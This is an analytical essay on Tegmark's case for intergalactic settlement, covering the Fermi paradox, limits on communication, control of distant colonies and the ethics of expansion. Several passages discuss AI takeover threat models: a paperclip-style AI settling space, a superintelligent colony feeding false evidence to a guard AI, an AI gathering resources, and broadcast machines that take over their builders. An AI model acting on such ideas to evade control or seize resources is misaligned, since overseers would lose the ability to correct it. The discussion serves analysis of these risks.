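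One explanation is that such expansion is impossible. Perhaps machines can automate only so much, or complex equipment cannot survive millions of years in space. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that the limit would have to hold for every technology that any species ever invents. That is a fair point if the limit is engineering skill, but a physical limit, such as dust dense enough to destroy every fast probe, would apply to every species automatically.

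Another possibility is that nobody chooses to expand this way. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a wise civilization would not build self-replicating probes, because copying errors could produce machines that run out of control and consume the galaxy. Barlow answers that exploring the galaxy would take about 4 × 10^11 copies, far fewer than the 10^16 cell divisions in a human lifetime. Designers could also limit the number of copies or generations, or send most stars a probe that cannot reproduce.

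Cell division goes wrong often enough to make cancer common, which makes the comparison with cells less reassuring. The comparison also fails at Tegmark's scale, because settling every star in 4 billion galaxies would take more than 10^21 copies, over 100,000 times the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime. Keeping the chain of copies short is a better safeguard, because errors build up from one generation to the next. Barlow's scheme takes about 1,000 generations to cross the Galaxy, while direct launch needs only two or three to reach every star. Tegmark's hops between stray stars would need many more.

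Even if nearly everyone heeds Sagan and Newman, a single exception would be enough to fill the sky with probes. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that every civilization would have to hold back, as would every group within it that can launch a probe, including enthusiasts, religious movements and people fleeing their rulers. They acknowledge an important gap in this argument, which is that the first civilization to expand might station probes everywhere to stop anyone else from expanding, but otherwise leave the galaxies alone. One decision long ago could then keep the galaxies unsettled without any agreement among later species.

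### Tegmark's case that we are alone

Tegmark prefers a simpler explanation, which is that there is probably no other advanced civilization in our observable universe. He argues for this in the section "Are We Alone?" in chapter 6. Because we know so little about the odds that life and then intelligence will arise, the distance to our nearest neighbors could be 10^20 meters, 10^30 or 10^100, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. The edge of the Galaxy is about 10^21 meters away and the edge of the observable universe about 10^26. If neighbors were typically much closer than 10^21 meters, the Galaxy would hold many civilizations and we would probably have noticed one. That leaves only five powers of ten in which neighbors could be inside the observable universe but unseen, and a far larger range beyond it.

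The result depends on the upper end of the range, which nothing in the argument fixes. If the distance to our nearest neighbors is equally likely to fall in any power of ten from 10^21 to 10^X meters, the chance that they are inside the observable universe is 5/(X − 21). That is 6 percent if X is 100, but 50 percent if X is 31. The abundance of civilizations is the product of many uncertain factors, which is a good reason to spread the odds widely. But multiplying many independent factors usually gives a distribution with a peak, not one that is flat over 80 powers of ten.

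The argument also depends on the settlement scenario. If travel between stars is very hard, the Galaxy could contain civilizations we have not noticed, and the lower cutoff does not hold. If travel is as easy as Armstrong and Sandberg think, the cutoff should be much farther out. Their 2.6 million galaxies fill a sphere with a radius of about 10^25 meters, so neighbors within it with a 2-billion-year head start should already be here. Only one power of ten would then remain, which strengthens Tegmark's conclusion.

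### What Olson expects us to see

The same starting assumption can lead to the opposite conclusion. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson (2020) follows Tegmark in giving each power of ten equal weight, but applies this assumption to how often expanding civilizations appear. He then adds the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that favors theories under which more observers would be in exactly our situation.

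This changes the odds in two ways. A universe where expanding civilizations appear more often should also contain more young civilizations like ours, so the rule gives more weight to high rates. But if the rate is too high, expanding civilizations will already have filled space and left no room for us. Together these effects narrow the plausible rates to a range of about three powers of ten, however wide the original range. If v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed, the chance that at least one such civilization is visible is 1 − v³, and the expected number of visible ones is 1/v³ − 1.

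| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Chance that at least one is visible | Expected number visible |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 96% | 26 |
| 50% | 88% | 7 |
| 80% | 49% | 1 |
| 99% | 3% | 0.03 |

The chance is lower for faster civilizations because they arrive soon after their light does. The estimates cover the full sky out to great distances, so the searches so far do not refute them. Olson considers the self-indication assumption the weakest part of the argument. It gives almost the same answer whatever one assumes about the history of planets and life, which he thinks may be a reason to distrust it.

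Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, apply the same rule to how fast probes can travel. Slow expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours, so the rule divides the weight on each speed by v³. This multiplies a person's starting odds favoring a speed of 10 percent of light speed over one of 90 percent by 729. For anyone who accepts the rule, a search that found no expanding civilizations would make fast probes more plausible than they seemed before the search. It would partly reverse the shift toward slow speeds, or fully reverse it if the search were complete and certain.

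## What Tegmark concludes, and the arguments over it

### Whether anyone would choose to expand

Tegmark concludes that if an intelligence explosion happens, intergalactic settlement is possible and only its speed is uncertain. He treats laser sails and seed probes as a lower limit, since people thought of them and a superintelligence could probably do better. This reasoning holds only if those designs would work. A superintelligence could design a better brake, but its probes would still have to travel through the dust in intergalactic space.

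A civilization that can expand will do so only if it chooses to. Tegmark expects it to choose expansion because more matter helps with almost any goal. Armstrong and Sandberg list five more specific motives. Their list mostly describes a civilization of many groups that can each act alone, but an intelligence explosion could leave one AI or one government in charge. The right-hand column below shows what would remain of each motive in that case.

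| Motive | If one AI or government decides |
|---|---|
| Some groups want to settle space | Disappears, unless the decision-maker wants it too |
| Some groups want to escape a dominant power | Disappears, if they cannot get a launcher |
| The dominant power wants to stop others from leaving | Weakens, since guarding the launchers at home is cheaper |
| Spreading out protects against disasters | Survives for exploding stars, weakens for civil war |
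| Claiming galaxies keeps rivals from using them | Survives as long as other civilizations might exist |

The last two motives don't require much settlement. A few distant colonies would do as a backup, and probes sent to keep rivals out could sit idle. If a single decision-maker were in charge, settlement on Tegmark's scale would therefore depend on how much it wanted more resources, and it could prevent settlement altogether. With many independent groups, settlement could begin as long as any one of them wanted it. The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Tegmark's claim that only the speed is in question is most convincing if power stays divided.

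### People as data

Tegmark says it is easy to bring humans to a galaxy that AI has settled, "if humans have succeeded in making the AI have this goal". The earlier steps in the scenario don't require people. An AI that wanted to fill space with computers or paper clips would use the same sails and probes and send the same kind of blueprints, so the ease of settlement is no reason to expect that people will share in it. That ease also means a mistake about the AI's goals could spread from one planet to billions of galaxies.

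Bringing people along as brain scans would take very little material. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that describing the connections in a human brain takes about 100 terabytes of data. At the density they give for storing data in diamond, scans of all eight billion people alive would fit in about 130 grams. An AI could carry that much even if it had only a slight wish to include people, though without that wish it would have no reason to. Nobody can make such a scan yet, and philosophers disagree about whether a person built from one would be the original or only a copy.

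Tegmark's later public statements focus on this condition. In the interview *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025), he warns that we are creating an "alien species" that would replace us. On the podcast Lever Time, he argues for taking another ten years, if necessary, to solve the safety problem first, after which life could flourish for billions of years and across much of the cosmos. We would lose almost nothing on that scale by waiting, since at the rate Ord calculated, ten years would put about 30 galaxies out of reach.

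### How distance limits contact

Tegmark expects dark energy to split a civilization that has settled a million galaxies, over tens of billions of years, into thousands of regions that can no longer contact one another. The largest would be clusters of about a thousand galaxies held together by gravity. Before then, a superintelligence might try to gather matter into its home cluster. Using the gravity of stars and black holes to fling other stars there would move only a tiny fraction of the mass, so Tegmark suggests turning outlying galaxies into spacecraft or beams of light. Wormholes, or shortcuts through space, could keep distant regions in contact, but they require matter with negative density, which may not exist.

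Many colonies would be out of contact with home from the day the probe lands. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, derives this from a limit on how far light can travel. Light leaving now can cover at most 16.6 billion light-years of comoving distance. In the time a probe takes to travel a distance R at a fraction v of light speed, light could cover R/v. Each message between the colony and home then adds another R. A colony can therefore exchange n messages with home, one after another, only if R/v + nR is no more than 16.6 billion light-years. The share of the final settled volume that meets this condition is 1/(1 + vn)^3, which gives the figures below.

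| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Can never signal home | Can signal home but never get a reply | Can signal home and get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 21% | 36% |
| 50% | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| 80% | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| 99% | 87% | 9% | 4% |

Half of the volume is permanently silent at about 26 percent of light speed, and the share rises to seven-eighths as the speed approaches that of light. Nearby galaxies could communicate far more. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 messages with NGC 300, a galaxy 6 million light-years away, but only about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away.

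Despite this limit, Tegmark's blueprints can reach any place a probe can if the home civilization sends them early enough. But with probes traveling at half the speed of light, 70 percent of the colonies could never report back that they had landed, that the antenna was faulty or that the local asteroids lacked some metal. The home civilization would have to transmit without knowing whether anyone was receiving. A distant colony would have to rely on neighboring colonies for help, and they would then have as much influence over it as the home civilization does.

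### Rewards, threats and resources sent home

Tegmark imagines a central hub that uses rewards or threats to hold together colonies that are still in contact. He expects trade in goods to end because anyone who can rearrange matter can make anything locally. Information would become the main thing worth sending. The hub could offer answers to hard problems, new technology, protection, and a backup copy of a colony's mind.

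In his example of a threat, the hub places a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, next to a colony. A white dwarf explodes if its mass passes about 1.4 times that of the Sun, and this one is just below the limit. A guard AI checks whether the colony has paid its taxes and, if it hasn't, drops enough matter on the star to make it explode. The guard is deliberately simple so that nothing can change its loyalty. Against a whole galaxy, the hub could threaten to feed gas to the central black hole until radiation made much of the galaxy uninhabitable.

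A simple guard seems unlikely to control a superintelligent colony, which might remove mass from the white dwarf or feed the guard false evidence. Tegmark also expects all advanced civilizations to reach the same technological limits, so the hub would have no better technology than its colonies. The threat would also be pointless beyond Olson's limit, because no tax sent from there could ever reach the hub.

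A government that doubts it can rule distant colonies might instead send machines that harvest energy and matter and ship them home, but cannot support an independent society. This would sacrifice most of the gain. If the cargo returns at the speed at which the probe went out, the round trip has to fit into the time otherwise available for a one-way journey, which halves the reachable distance and cuts the reachable volume to an eighth. Harvesters that copy themselves would also need many of the abilities of a seed probe, so the government would still have to trust machines it could not supervise. If it can build machines that keep their goals that reliably, it could probably trust colonies too.

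The same limit applies to an AI that cares only about its home planet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even such an AI would keep gathering resources from space, to plan better and fortify its home. Olson points out that the benefit falls to zero where nothing can be sent back, so this AI would presumably stop there and leave up to seven-eighths of the volume unsettled. Expansion would continue, whether or not the founders' goals survived, if the settlers of each galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next.

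### Whether settlers would become reckless

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that this kind of independent expansion selects for speed, whatever the founders wanted. If colonies at the frontier can keep up with it and still multiply, some of their descendants could give up part of that growth for extra speed, pull ahead and take the next stars first. This continues until the leading colonies travel as fast as they can while only just replacing themselves. On average, one of the probes such a colony launches survives to found another colony, and the rest of its effort goes into speed. Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary, that colonies act independently, that nobody can enforce claims to unsettled stars, and that the process runs long enough for selection to work.

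Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's result depends on many generations of short jumps. Direct launch involves too few generations for values to drift much, and having fewer generations also makes central control easier. This argument doesn't apply to Tegmark's scheme, because crossing the Galaxy 10 light-years at a time takes 10,000 hops. Exact copying of software would protect a colony's goals from random errors, but a colony that learns could still change its goals.

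Even with direct launch, rival groups at home could race to launch first. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) concedes that the direct-launch model is not optimized for speed and that internal competition might lead to different strategies. However, the speed of light limits how much a group can gain by being reckless. Even over a billion light-years, a probe at 99 percent of light speed arrives only about 10 million years after light would, so a careful civilization using such probes would still arrive first if its head start were longer than 10 million years.

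### Spreading by message

Cosmic spam, Moravec's idea of broadcasting plans for a machine that takes over whoever builds it, would travel faster than any probe. It works only if the receiving civilization is listening, recognizes and decodes the signal, and has the industry to build the machine, yet is naive enough to switch on something it doesn't understand. The civilization must also have no superintelligence of its own that could spot the trap.

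Few civilizations would fit that description for long. Tegmark quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that machines may overtake humans only a century or two from now and then persist for billions of years. If other species develop similarly, each is vulnerable for a few centuries, and a sender would have to keep broadcasting for billions of years to catch them. The method also works only if other civilizations are within range, and Tegmark believes there are probably none in our observable universe. He says advanced civilizations have little reason not to try it, but a broadcast would reveal the sender to anyone too advanced to fall for it. His advice to be highly suspicious of alien messages is sensible even if such messages are unlikely, because following it takes almost no effort.

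### Responsibility for an empty universe

Tegmark argues that if we are alone, human extinction would waste the future of the whole observable universe, and that people alive today have an enormous responsibility to prevent it. He measures that future in simulated lives. A brain that runs on 13 watts for a hundred years uses the energy contained in about half a milligram of matter. Tegmark assumes that future computers could run a mind on a quadrillionth of that, so the matter within reach would be enough for over 10^69 lives. Bostrom makes more cautious assumptions about energy and estimates 10^58. Both figures count simulated people, who on most views matter morally only if a simulation can be conscious. Tegmark leaves that question open.

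Some philosophers deny that possible lives create duties. They hold that an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone, and that never existing is bad for nobody. Jan Narveson said in the 1970s that morality favors making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction would be terrible for those who die in it, but the missing 10^58 lives would add nothing to the loss. Derek Parfit raised a serious difficulty. Our policies affect who is born, so if we ruin the planet, the people who later live on it would not have existed otherwise, and the view seems to imply that we have wronged none of them. Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. For them, the possible suffering of future people counts against settlement, but their possible happiness does not count in its favor.

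In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist Adam Becker argues that visions of superintelligence and space empires present speculative technology as nearly inevitable and make present problems look trivial beside an imagined future. This criticism applies less to Tegmark's totals, which he presents as limits set by physics, than to his conclusion about responsibility, which also depends on a reasonable chance of getting anywhere near those limits.

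That chance may be tiny. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024) disputes the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the greater the risk of extinction, the less likely a vast future becomes. With a 10 percent risk of extinction every century, the chance of surviving the 300,000 years that Tegmark's example needs to cross the Galaxy is about 10^-137. Multiplying that by 10^69 lives gives an expected total of practically zero. For the size of the future to matter, the risk must fall sharply and stay low. Settlement might achieve this, since a disaster on one world would no longer kill everyone.

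The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues the reverse in *Dark Skies* (2020). Anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one toward it, and settlements on separate worlds could become rivals with no common government. The philosopher Émile Torres made a similar argument about interstellar settlement in 2018. Settlers would evolve into different species with different values and weapons, and no central authority could police them across such distances. Each species would have reason to strike first, so expansion could produce endless war and suffering on an enormous scale. Torres concludes that we should delay expansion as long as possible.

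*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that any plan for space must consider the risk of suffering on this scale, but calls the picture of universal war largely flawed. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg observes that distance protects people, because a missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive and its target can move. Distance gives a planet less protection against very fast weapons, because the planet cannot move out of the way and would have little warning. A weapon launched from 10 light-years away at 99 percent of light speed would arrive about five weeks after its launch became visible.

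Other dangers besides war could grow with the number of colonies. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone (2025) warns of events that could destroy a whole galaxy, such as attacks by hostile self-replicating machines or vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would spread at light speed. Spreading out gives little protection against these events, and every independent colony is another place where one could start. If each of 100 billion settled systems had a one-in-100-billion chance per century of triggering such an event, the chance of at least one in the Galaxy would be 63 percent per century. A commenter replied that superintelligence would come first and keep every colony under control. Superintelligence also comes first in Tegmark's scenario, but Stone thinks the first mission could leave before then. Dark energy also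 limits the damage by preventing a disaster from ever reaching galaxies that are far enough away.

The two sides disagree mainly about control. Weak control over colonies allows the wars that Torres describes and the race that Hanson describes. Control strong enough to prevent both would spread one set of goals through billions of galaxies, with little chance of correcting them later. Tegmark's conclusion does not depend on settling this dispute, because avoiding extinction keeps both options open. The philosopher Peter Singer argues in an essay published by Common Dreams (2021) that we should reduce the risk of extinction in ways that also benefit people alive now or soon. Such work is worthwhile even if no one ever settles other galaxies.

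### Who should decide

The first group to control superintelligence may be able to make the decision alone. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that such a group could seize the resources of space and block everyone else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races for these resources among the hard-to-reverse decisions that could come in quick succession once AI accelerates research.

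Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends delaying large-scale space settlement and resource extraction, for two reasons. First, the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company with a brief lead could outgrow all others without using force. Second, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System, and the way they are first divided could last almost indefinitely. New space laws could make travel beyond the Solar System, or claims to what is there, conditional on international agreement. Other limits could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

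Such rules might be easy to pass now because hardly anyone expects to need them, but for the same reason governments don't discuss them seriously. Current US policy is very permissive toward private extraction in space. The rules would have to be enforced before launch because, as Armstrong and Sandberg point out, a group that leaves for the most distant galaxies fast enough can't be caught by the time anyone works out which way it went.
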